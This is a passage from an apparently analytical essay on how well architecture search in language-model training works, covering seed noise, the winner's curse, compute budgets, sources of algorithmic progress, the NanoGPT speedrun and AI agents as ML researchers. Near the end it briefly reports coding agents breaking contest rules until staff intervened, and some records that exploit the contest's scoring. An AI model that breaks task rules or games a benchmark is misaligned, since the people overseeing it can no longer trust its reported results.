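At 3 billion weights, all seven candidates that finished training beat the baseline, including two that had been indistinguishable from it at the smaller size. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that small gains persist, but they trained the 3-billion baseline only once. If all seven changes had no effect, the baseline would come last of the eight networks one time in eight. The smallest lead, 0.009, is more than four times the σ measured at 1.2 billion weights, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result unless the noise is larger at 3 billion. The order of the seven also changed. The rank correlation between the two sizes, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.43 (the paper gives −0.27), which with seven designs is compatible with no relationship.

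### How much seed noise hides

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run with a new seed to measuring an object twice to learn how precise a ruler is. Few teams repeat runs this way for large models. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) says that replication with independent seeds is uncommon in pretraining comparisons at its scale, and cites two studies of models with 1 to 8 billion weights that ran each method once. The usual reason is the compute required. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) says it used mostly single runs because its 3-billion-weight experiments had already used about 1.07 trillion tokens.

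Comparing two architectures with one training run each can be misleading. In *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), one version of a 123-million-weight network led another at 30 successive checkpoints. Further runs with different random seeds showed that the first pair had combined the best result for one version with the worst for the other. The 30 checkpoints weren't independent evidence, because they all came from the same two runs.

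The size of the noise depends on which score is used. In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found that changing the starting weights or the order of the data can move accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. That is about ten times the σ in the 2026 test, and much of the difference probably comes from averaging over tasks. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on different hardware, one task moved by 0.029 and another by 0.021 in the opposite direction, while the average of all twelve moved by 0.0001. Their σ may also be too low, because they report in one passage that each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, but in an appendix that the order stayed fixed.

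Noise can also hide good changes. Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which mix each position with the three before it. Their benefit to transformers was mostly invisible after training on 100 billion tokens. With 1 to 2 trillion tokens, the worst run with the layers beat the best run without them in all four settings, and average accuracy rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Allen-Zhu's test was not independent, since Allen-Zhu had developed the layers, and the recipe also changed how the network encodes positions. But it shows that a change can be worth having even if it is "indistinguishable" in a short comparison like the 2026 test, which used only 23 billion tokens.

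### The winner's curse

The best of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a researcher tests *N* changes that have no effect and reports the best-scoring one. Each score is the baseline's true accuracy plus seed noise with standard deviation σ.

With two changes, the better one lies above the average of the pair by half the difference between them. The average difference between two normally distributed scores is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13σ, so the winner looks 0.56σ better than it is. For any *N*, the probability that every score lies less than *x* standard deviations above the true value is $\Phi(x)^N$. Taking the derivative gives the distribution of the highest score, and its average is

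$$E[\text{lead of the best}] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the normal density. The third column below uses σ = 0.0021. Zhao and colleagues warn that any claimed gain below about 0.005 is within seed variance, and the last column shows how often the best of *N* worthless changes would exceed that threshold.

| Worthless changes tried | Average lead of the best | Lead in accuracy | Chance of exceeding 0.005 |
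|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.0039 | 16% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 0.0053 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 0.0068 | over 99% |

The threshold works well for one change chosen in advance but fails for the best of 100, because the average winner passes it without being better than the baseline. These figures assume that the researcher knows the baseline's true accuracy. If the baseline is a single run, the average lead is the same but the results vary more, so false winners are more common for small *N*.

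A lead of 0.006 is therefore good evidence if it came from a single attempt, but very poor evidence if it was the best of a thousand, as with the random image networks of Radosavovic and colleagues. The same problem arises when 100 teams each test one idea and only the best result is published.

Real changes are not all worthless, so selection still does some good. If the true gains of proposed changes follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, the expected true gain behind a measured gain *d* is

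$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,d$$

If τ equals σ, for example, a measured gain will on average be half as large in a retest. Nobody has measured τ for transformer changes.

### Publication, adoption and automated selection

Publication selects only weakly for changes that hold up in an independent test. Nearly all of the 19 changes came with a published claim of improvement, but only six looked better in the 2026 test, and chance alone would produce about two of those. Five were clearly worse. Although the winner's curse can explain why a gain vanishes, it can't explain a loss of 30σ, so those five designs must depend on the scale, training recipe or version for which their inventors reported success. Both the winner's curse and this dependence fit the middle claim's prediction that winners of noisy comparisons lose some of their advantage elsewhere, although the dependence has less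 to do with noise than with testing each design in only one setting.

Adoption seems to select better, because many teams have to try a change in their own code before it becomes standard. RMS normalisation and gated layers helped in the 2021 test, and both are now part of the usual decoder. None of the five clearly harmful changes is part of the standard design that Zhao and colleagues describe. *Parametric or Nonparametric RMSNorm?*, a small experiment by lucaslingle, compared RMS normalisation with and without learned scale factors. The version with scale factors, which LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek use, reached a slightly lower loss (2.240 against 2.253). The agreement between adoption and the 2021 test is partly circular, because the test results may have encouraged people to adopt the winners.

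Useful changes can also go unadopted. In 2021, the automated search in *Primer* found that a short convolution inside attention helped transformers, but the idea did not become standard. Canon layers generalize this idea, and Allen-Zhu reports that two large open models, Inkling and Marin, have since added short convolutions. If the benefit is real, most transformer builders ignored a useful change for about five years.

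Automating the search would not by itself improve selection if the score were just as noisy. An automated search would usually try more candidates, so the winner's score would be more inflated. Stopping weak candidates early can also remove good ones. In the 2021 test, the mixture of softmaxes had a worse loss than the baseline after an eighth of the training (2.227 against 2.182) but a better one at the end (1.821 against 1.838). A rule that dropped candidates doing worse than the baseline at the earlier point would have eliminated it.

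Besides its complete log, the program has the advantage that it can follow a fixed rule for retesting candidates. Averaging *k* runs divides the noise by $\sqrt{k}$. Testing 250 worthless candidates four times each, instead of 1,000 once each, reduces the winner's average false lead from 3.24σ to about 1.4σ, but fewer ideas get tried. People can do the same, but confirming small gains takes a lot of computation. At σ = 0.0021, detecting a true gain of 0.002 with 80% probability takes about 17 runs of each network. Each 1.2-billion-weight run took 16 hours on eight processors, so testing a single change would take more than 4,000 processor-hours.

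## How many trials the field makes, and what they yield

Papers seldom report how many trials they took, but one team has published a count of every training job behind a paper, and the budgets of several automated searches are public. These figures and conference statistics allow a rough estimate of how many trials the field makes in a year. Researchers have also measured how much new methods have reduced the computing needed to train a language model, which gives some idea of what the trials have yielded.

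### One paper, 4,789 training jobs

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) examines the logs of all the training behind a 2018 paper that introduced LISA, a transformer-based network for labeling parts of speech and working out the grammatical structure of sentences. The 2018 paper won a best-paper award at a language-processing conference.

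Over 172 days, the LISA team ran 123 small grid searches, with 4,789 jobs in total. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which indicates a crash, and the longest lasted nine days. Together the jobs took 9,998 GPU-days, equivalent to about 58 GPUs running continuously for the whole period. This was about 2,000 times the 120 GPU-hours it took to train a single model. Strubell and colleagues estimate that renting the GPUs would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000.

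The log is strong evidence that people designed this one network through a lot of trial and error. It is less informative about architecture, because the grid searches covered hyperparameters and the published count doesn't separate different designs from different settings of the same design. A prize-winning project may also have used more trials than most.

In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) used a similar amount of GPU time for far fewer trials. They compared architecture settings for translation networks in several hundred runs, which took more than 250,000 GPU-hours, or about 10,400 GPU-days. Two years earlier, Jozefowicz and colleagues' mutation program had tried 230,000 configurations of recurrent cells.

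### What automated searches cost

Automated searches usually run more trials than these human projects but spend less time on each. The processors in the table differ in speed, so the processor-days are only roughly comparable.

| Project | Who chose the trials | Trials | Processor-days | Hours per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | People | 4,789 | 9,998 (GPU) | 50 |
| Translation study by Britz and colleagues | People | Several hundred | Over 10,400 (GPU) | Hundreds |
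| AmoebaNet | Program | 20,000 | About 3,150 (GPU) | 3.8 |
| Evolved Transformer | Program | 15,000 | 1,360 (TPU) | 2.2 |
| Primer | Program | 25,000 | 1,146 (TPU) | 1.1 |

The AmoebaNet search ran on 450 GPUs for about a week. Real and colleagues reran the reinforcement-learning method behind NASNet on the same GPUs and stopped it once it had tried the same number of networks, so a NASNet search took about as much computation. Zoph and Le had earlier tried 15,000 candidates in their search for a recurrent cell.

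A single search accounts for only part of the computation used in the research around it. To compare evolution, reinforcement learning and random choice, Real and colleagues ran each method five times. These 15 searches trained 300,000 networks and took about 47,000 GPU-days, nearly five times as much as the LISA project. Before that, they had tried five configurations of the evolutionary program and eight learning rates for the reinforcement-learning one. They were therefore informally searching over search programs, and each trial in that search contained thousands of smaller trials.

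In a well-known estimate, Strubell and colleagues also calculated that the search for the Evolved Transformer would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide on ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by Patterson and colleagues, puts the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower. Patterson's team included the people who had run the search, so it had access to the original records but also a stake in the result.

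Much of the discrepancy came from a misunderstanding about the size of the networks. The search ran for 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues assumed that each step trained the large version of the transformer on eight GPUs, which takes 0.00028 hours:

$$979{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00028 \times 8 \approx 2.2 \text{ million GPU-hours}$$

The program had actually scored its candidates using a smaller network and an eighth as much text per step. A single GPU could have handled each step in 0.00012 hours:

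$$979{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00012 \times 1 \approx 117{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The second figure is 18.7 times lower. Google's more efficient processors and data centre account for the other factor of about five. Patterson and colleagues concede that the original paper scattered the necessary details over several sections.

The error affected only the GPU estimate. Strubell and colleagues also estimated that the search would take 32,623 hours on TPUs, or 1,359 days, almost exactly the 1,360 days that Patterson and colleagues report. But the GPU estimate drew the attention, and some press reports wrongly presented it as the figure for training a single model. With the correction, the search would have taken about 4,900 GPU-days, roughly half as many as the LISA project. An automated search known for its heavy use of computing thus probably used less than the experiments behind one human-designed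 network.

Patterson and colleagues also calculate that using the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a Google chatbot, saved 48.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 15 times what the search had emitted. That saving depends on the design being more efficient outside translation, and Narang and colleagues' independent test casts doubt on that.

### An estimate for one year

The yearly size of the informal search is the number of papers that test architectures, times the trials per paper, times the GPU-hours per trial. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 34,828 accepted papers at eight machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2022 to 2024, or about 11,600 a year. Only some of these papers test architectures, but the count also leaves out the main computer-vision conferences.

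Hao and colleagues studied papers on foundation models, large networks that people adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs, and the median project in their survey of 229 first authors lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for 123 days would provide about 11,800 GPU-hours.

Nobody has measured how many trials an average paper takes. The examples so far range from a few dozen runs, in Zhao and colleagues' test of transformer changes, to the 4,789 jobs run for LISA. The first three rows below are therefore assumptions, and the others follow by multiplication.

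| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year that test architectures | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Trials per paper | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| GPU-hours per trial | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| Trials a year | 50,000 | 600,000 | 10 million |
| GPU-hours a year | 250,000 | 9 million | 500 million |
| Trials compared with one AmoebaNet search | 2.5 times | 30 times | 500 times |
| GPU-hours compared with one AmoebaNet search | 3 times | 120 times | 6,600 times |

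The middle column implies 3,000 GPU-hours per paper, equal to four GPUs running for a quarter of a 123-day project. The high column implies 50,000, more than four GPUs could supply even running for the whole project. That average is still possible, because a few very large projects can raise it far above the median. In Hao and colleagues' data, the average number of GPUs was 46.

Even the low estimate exceeds the number of trials in one automated search, so "massive" is a fair word for the informal search as a whole. But the field's lead in trials is smaller than one might expect when comparing thousands of researchers with one program. The 15 searches in Real and colleagues' comparison trained half as many networks as the entire field trains in a year, by the middle estimate. The field's lead in computing is larger, and GPU-hours understate it because the GPUs in recent papers are many times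 faster than the ones Real and colleagues used.

### What the estimate leaves out

The table covers only accepted papers, so it omits abandoned and rejected projects. It may also omit failures within accepted projects if authors report only the runs they used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs reported in the paper with the number its first author gave in the survey. The survey number was higher in 46% of cases, and respondents suggested that the additional GPUs could have gone to experiments left out of the paper.

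Teams sometimes repeat one another's unpublished failures, so the field has tried fewer different designs than it has run trials.

The largest omission is probably work inside companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released.

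The $5 billion total depends on an accounting assumption. The reports gave $3 billion for training, plus $1 billion for research spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. The final runs' share of the total is about 10% under that assumption, 12% without the doubling, and 8% if the period is three years, so the assumption hardly affects the conclusion.

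Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026). Final runs took about 12% of spending on research computing at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, though both estimates are uncertain. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments often leave processors idle between runs or while researchers fix errors.

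At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Epoch AI assumes, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on other research would buy 1.5 to 3 billion GPU-hours, three to six times the high estimate for all published architecture research. The share that went to testing architectures is unknown, but if it was even 2%, OpenAI's architecture trials alone used more computing than the middle estimate for all published architecture research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, although this covers more than research.

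### Why a human trial and a program's trial differ

A count of trials gives a three-minute crash the same weight as a nine-day training run. Trials in automated searches also vary in length. In the Evolved Transformer search, more than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed to pass the first checkpoint, and stopping them there cut training from a possible 3.6 billion steps to 979 million.

AmoebaNet's program mutated networks at random, but a researcher can choose a trial to distinguish between two explanations of an earlier failure, and may learn from how training goes wrong as well as from the final score. One human trial can therefore be worth many random mutations. But a program's trials use the same code and training procedure, which makes their results easier to compare. The ratios in the table compare only the amount of experimentation, so they can't show which kind of search is more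 efficient.

### Two changes account for most of the measured gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied what decades of such trials had produced for language models. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which changes were responsible.

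Gundlach and colleagues measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some loss with computation $C$ and a new method reaches the same loss with $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. For example, a method that needs a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10. Earlier work usually treated the gain as fixed, but Gundlach and colleagues allowed it to change with $C$.

The first experiments were ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million weights. Most changes brought small gains. SwiGLU had a gain of 1.17 over GELU, and rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position, had a gain of 1.44 over the original method. Moving normalisation from after each layer to before it had a gain of 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%.

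The gains from separate improvements also did not multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four improvements made after 2017. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They suggest that parts of a modern design depend on one another, so putting one old part into a new network does more harm than replacing all the parts together. An ablation can therefore overstate a part's historical contribution, which is another reason for caution about Spiro's collection of ablations.

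Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, after tuning the learning rate separately for each type. They fitted the results to

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *L* is the loss, 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and α are fitted numbers. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM needs to match a modern transformer trained with $C_T$:

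$$\frac{C_{LSTM}}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067\,-\,1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in computation therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the improvements after 2017 give about the same gain at every scale.

Extending these curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360. Since gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues used logarithms to divide the total among the changes:

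| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |

The second change is to the balance between network size and training text, not to the architecture. With a fixed amount of computation, developers can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. Guidance from 2020 favoured larger networks, but a 2022 study showed that size and text should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the 2020 guidance. The last row includes a factor of about 2, also taken from the literature, for mixture-of-experts networks such as the Switch Transformer.

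The main weakness is that the result is extrapolated from experiments with budgets about five orders of magnitude below those of 2023, so small errors in the exponents grow large. If the curves stay fixed at the smallest budgets in the fit, changing the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still account for most of the gain across that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better hyperparameters might improve the LSTM's scaling, a real possibility given how much Melis and colleagues improved it by tuning. They ran no experiments on training data, and the earlier estimate is 6.5 times their total.

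The concentration also depends on what counts as one change. The move from the LSTM to the transformer replaced a whole architecture with a package of parts, including attention and shortcuts, that researchers had already developed in other networks, so many earlier trials may have contributed to the 72% share. The share is still evidence against the idea that progress came mainly from steady tinkering with an established design, because most trials in the post-2017 search produced changes with little combined effect on training efficiency. Some of those changes had other benefits, such as more stable training.

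The middle claim treats the community as a search procedure, and these results show a problem with how that search selects methods. At the smallest scale tested, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, far below its estimated advantage at 2023 budgets. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods could even do worse than their rivals in small tests and better in large ones. A program that scores small networks and a team with four GPUs would both probably reject such a method, however many trials they ran.

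None of the automated searches covered so far produced a gain as large as the move to the transformer. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the Evolved Transformer matched the original transformer's quality about 1.3 times as fast, and Primer 4.2 times as fast. But both searches started from the transformer, so it is fairer to compare them with the human improvements made after 2017. The four that Gundlach and colleagues reversed had a combined gain of 1.33 according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 according to individual training runs. The searches' gains are similar in size, although they come from different tests.

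## The NanoGPT speedrun: a community search with a public record

Most of the trials in the estimates above have no public record. The NanoGPT speedrun is a much smaller search, but its successful steps are all public. It is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time, and a public log lists every record with its date, authors and, nearly always, the output of the run. People set all the early records. Since late 2025 the log has credited some records jointly to people and AI agents, so it now covers human and automated work on the same task.

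### The contest and its rules

The task in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) is to train a network on eight NVIDIA H100 processors to a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. That loss is a perplexity of $e^{3.28}$, or about 27. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest version, with 124 million weights, of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. His program took 45 minutes and became the first entry in May 2024. By February 2025 Jordan's repository listed 21 records, the fastest just under three minutes. The record was 39.9 seconds in October 2026, according to the list in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026), and Brunborg claims to have cut it to 6.7 seconds.

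The rules allow almost any change, but contestants may not alter the stream of training and validation tokens or add compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require a long untimed compilation. Jordan introduced the second rule after the 21st record, and together with another change to the timing, it raised that record's time from 176 to 179.8 seconds. One contestant reached 2.77 minutes with a better tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Jordan lists the run as interesting but outside the rules. People therefore set the search space in the speedrun, and they narrow it when somebody finds a shortcut they don't want to reward.

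A third rule guards against lucky seeds. Contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. A one-sided *t*-test is the usual way to check this:

$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{L}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the average loss of *n* runs and *s* their standard deviation. For example, if ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.002, *t* must reach 2.82, so the average loss must be 3.2782 or lower.

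This is a stricter standard than most of the papers on transformer changes met, but it doesn't remove the winner's curse. A contestant who tries 100 designs whose true average is exactly 3.28 can expect one to pass. The test also covers only the loss, not the time, even though some recent records saved less than half a second.

Passing the test also doesn't show that the change named in the log caused the saving. A better design usually lowers the loss, and the contestant then shortens training until the loss is back near 3.28. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a student team's record in which a new gate on the attention layers allowed 30 fewer training steps and saved 0.6 seconds. If the previous record's loss was below 3.28, part of such a saving could come from using up that margin.

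### The log as a search trace

The table gives eight of the records. The first four come from Jordan's repository and the other four from Brunborg's list. The last two numbers come from counting the entries in that list.

| Record | Change | Main type | Time | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary position encoding | Hyperparameter, architecture | 45 → 31.4 min | 30% |
| 3 | Muon, a new optimizer | Optimizer | 31.4 → 24.9 min | 21% |
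| 5 | Squared ReLU, QK-Norm, new starting weights, padded embeddings | Mostly architecture | 22.3 → 15.2 min | 32% |
| 12 | Much longer text sequences, using a faster attention library | Low-level code, data handling | 7.2 → 5.03 min | 30% |
| 26 | Batches that start at document boundaries, longer learning-rate decay | Data handling, hyperparameter | 173.8 → 171.8 s | 1.1% |
| 62 | Extra embedding for each pair of neighbouring tokens | Architecture | 104.9 → 99.3 s | 5.3% |
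| 90 | More arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, merged operations, smaller queries and keys | Mostly low-level code | 73.8 → 67.8 s | 8.1% |
| 92 | Six or more changes, including a large table of token sequences and a new optimizer | Mixed | 67.56 → 39.9 s | 40.9% |

Only some of these changes concern architecture. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records and found that architecture dominated the early ones, attention and parallel computing came next, and optimizers and low-level code became more prominent later. Faster code was probably not the main source of the overall gain. Between the first program and the February 2025 version, training time fell by a factor of 15, while the training text fell by a factor of about 14, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* similarly estimates that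 reductions in the amount of arithmetic track the fall in record times well, though the estimates came from AI agents asked to reconstruct the figures.

Many of the ideas came from outside the contest. In METR's classification, imported techniques made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, imported techniques account for about 55% of the gain and inventions for about 14%. Squared ReLU, which *Primer* found through automated search, was added in record 5 together with QK-Norm. These shares depend on the judgement of one author, who sorted the records with the help of an AI coding agent.

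The log also records people building on one another's work within days. In December 2024 the contestant KoszarskyB added "value embeddings", extra learned lists of numbers that the network mixes into its attention values. A paper from the same year inspired the idea. Four days later leloykun and YouJiacheng combined value embeddings with a pattern of shortcuts that brendanh0gan had introduced in November. YouJiacheng then split the embeddings and removed some of them in the next two records. In 2026 contestants were still regrouping and retuning them.

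Some steps reversed earlier ones. Record 8 saved 10% by giving the embedding table and the output layer separate weights. Record 51 made them share weights again and saved 2.5%. Record 53 started training with shared weights and separated them two thirds of the way through. Record 73 added a version of HyperConnections, one of the clear failures in the 2026 test, and record 77 replaced it with a single saved value, which made training faster still. As with the ConvNeXt changes, how much a part helped depended on the rest of the design at the time.

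### Shrinking gains and missing failures

The first 20 improvements cut the time by an average of 13% each, and the next 70 by 1.4% each. Inventions became more common as the gains shrank. Muon was the only one METR found among the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the later ones. Early contestants could take large gains from published work, and once they had used those, new ideas had to improve on an already fast program. Record 92 breaks the pattern, but it combines so many changes that readers can't tell from its entry which ones mattered.

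Like the published literature, the log contains only successes. The student team behind the 0.6-second gain had first run dozens of failed experiments with optimizers, activation functions and training schedules. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and used a language model to estimate the work behind each record. According to The Decoder, both methods gave about 16 hours of human work per 1% of speed-up, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up METR was studying took about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. METR calls the estimate very uncertain.

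### Asking agents to repeat the records

The log lets researchers test whether a program can take the same steps as people. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) turned the first 21 records into 19 tasks, leaving out one that had only upgraded a software library. In each task, an agent received the program behind one record and had to match the next. It worked either without help or with hints about the human change, in the form of pseudocode, a description in plain language or a short paper. The score was the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

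$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}}$$

where $t_i$ is the time of the starting record, $t_{i+1}$ that of the next human record and $t'_{i+1}$ the agent's time. If people went from 12.0 to 10.8 minutes and the agent reached 11.4, it scored 0.5.

The agents combined a language model with a search procedure. The model edited the program, the computer ran it, and the model summarised the result. The procedure then usually branched from the fastest version so far, and some variants also went back to repair a failed one. This is the evolutionary loop with a language model in place of random mutation. Zhao, Magka and colleagues tried five such procedures with four models: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agents struggled to match the next human record even with detailed hints. The hints supplied the idea, so much of the difficulty lay in turning it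 into working code. Newer models have since overtaken the four tested.

### Agents in the record book

By April 2026, the official history credited four records jointly to an AI agent and a human. All four agents were built for machine-learning research. The times below come from Brunborg's list.

| Record | Agent | Change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Better distributed training and shortcut gates | 1.9 s (1.2%) |
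| 60 | Locus | Merged the steps of the loss calculation | 1.0 s (0.9%) |
| 69 | Aster | More efficient memory access | 0.4 s (0.5%) |
| 72 | Station | Higher minimum learning rate, shorter sequences early in training | 1.2 s (1.3%) |

METR judged all four changes shallow or moderate, and none an invention. But it found them similar to a random sample of recent human records, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Station also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody outside the teams knows how much the human partners directed the work, how many attempts failed or how much compute the agents used. In a later post, METR (2026) adds that agents' successes are more likely to be reported than their failures.

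Agents kept improving the program after April. In a June post, Wang (2026) credits a group called Recursive with using AI to cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. Brunborg's list goes from 79.2 to 76.26 seconds with no entry at 77.34, so the claim needs confirmation.

More systematic evidence comes from the contest's separate optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect, a company that supplies computing for AI, ran two coding agents on it, Codex and Claude. Humans beat the agents' result before the company had published its account, so it let the agents continue for another night. The staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become stuck on one method. In an important early correction, they explained that the goal was to keep improving the record after beating the initial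 target of 3,500 steps.

The company later compared 18 models in 153 autonomous runs. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best result is 2,726 steps, from Anthropic's Fable 5, which closed

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = 81.7\%$$

of the gap. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, closed 53.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. This is the same kind of fraction as in the 2025 benchmark, but the gap spans a longer stretch of human progress. The ranking is rough because it uses each model's best run and the models worked for different lengths of time. Fable 5 had closed only 41% after 24 hours and needed 8.7 days to reach its final score, while Opus 5's best run lasted 2.9 days.

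### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy set up a similar search on nanochat, his own program for training small language models. Fortune (2026) reports that his agent, "autoresearch", ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Unlike the speedrun's log, this count includes the failures, so it gives a success rate of about 3%. With that many trials, some of the 20 could have appeared to help only by chance. But when Karpathy applied all of them to a somewhat larger model, training took 11% less time, so at least some of the gains were real.

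Each experiment in autoresearch lasts five minutes. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha describes a 10.5-hour session, long enough for about 126 experiments, that improved the model's score by 2.82%. Halving the batch size, the amount of text used for each update of the weights, helped most. People had made the same kind of change in record 21 of the speedrun. The agent also changed the number of layers and found an improvement in the value embeddings, which the human maintainers had left without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Some of these gains may be specific to the set-up. For instance, a smaller batch allows more updates in five minutes but might not help in a longer run. The best design within a time limit also depends on the processor.

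### A clear score and uncertain transfer

Both contests suit automated search because a program can measure success within minutes and everybody agrees on the score. In most research, nobody knows in advance which measurement matters, and a useful result may take weeks of training to appear. An agent that does well in them has shown that it can propose and test changes to a small, well-documented program, though its training data may have included the relevant ideas. METR notes that starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from copying known solutions directly, but doesn't rule out borrowing from the wider literature.

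It is also unclear how much of the gain carries over to large models. Jordan accepts that some of the methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on its output scores. He tested one early version at 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times the usual size. It matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the small size, the records of that date were 3.4 to 3.8 times as fast as the original. The two ratios measure different things, but they suggest that much of the early gain survived. Muon is the method that has been used at the largest scale, in the very large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Nobody has run a comparable test for most of the later records, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the improvements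 made in 2025 had not been published anywhere else.

Some changes plainly exploit the contest. One late record saved 0.24 seconds by ruling out impossible token sequences during validation, which leaves training unchanged. Brunborg's claimed 6.7 seconds is harder to judge. His program uses idle processors to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as much as the February 2025 record used for training. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that are rare in the training text, such as excerpts from *Moby-Dick*, the loss falls from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, although most of the overall gain comes from ordinary phrases.

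Jordan's definition of the task requires only a valid probability model of the text, and a network with a lookup table can meet that requirement. The hints may also be useful in larger systems. But the 45-minute baseline had to store everything it learned in its weights, so the two times no longer measure progress on the same problem.

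## Language-model agents as architecture researchers

The agents in the NanoGPT contest worked on a program that people had already refined through dozens of records. Other projects have given language models the more open task of designing a new network. These projects differ in how many designs the agents tried and how much of the search people did themselves.

### One agent and about a hundred experiments

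In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a general-purpose language model work on an unusual image network for about ten weeks. A vision transformer normally cuts an image into patches and uses attention to relate them. In this network, attention relates channels, where each channel is the map of values that one filter produces across the whole image. Convolutions relate positions. Most published advice concerns ordinary attention, so the agent could not simply follow a known recipe.

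The agent submitted about 150 training jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, a hundredth of the computation behind the LISA paper. Each experiment went as follows:

1. The agent read the log of all earlier experiments.
2. After the first phase of the project, it could also search for papers and code.
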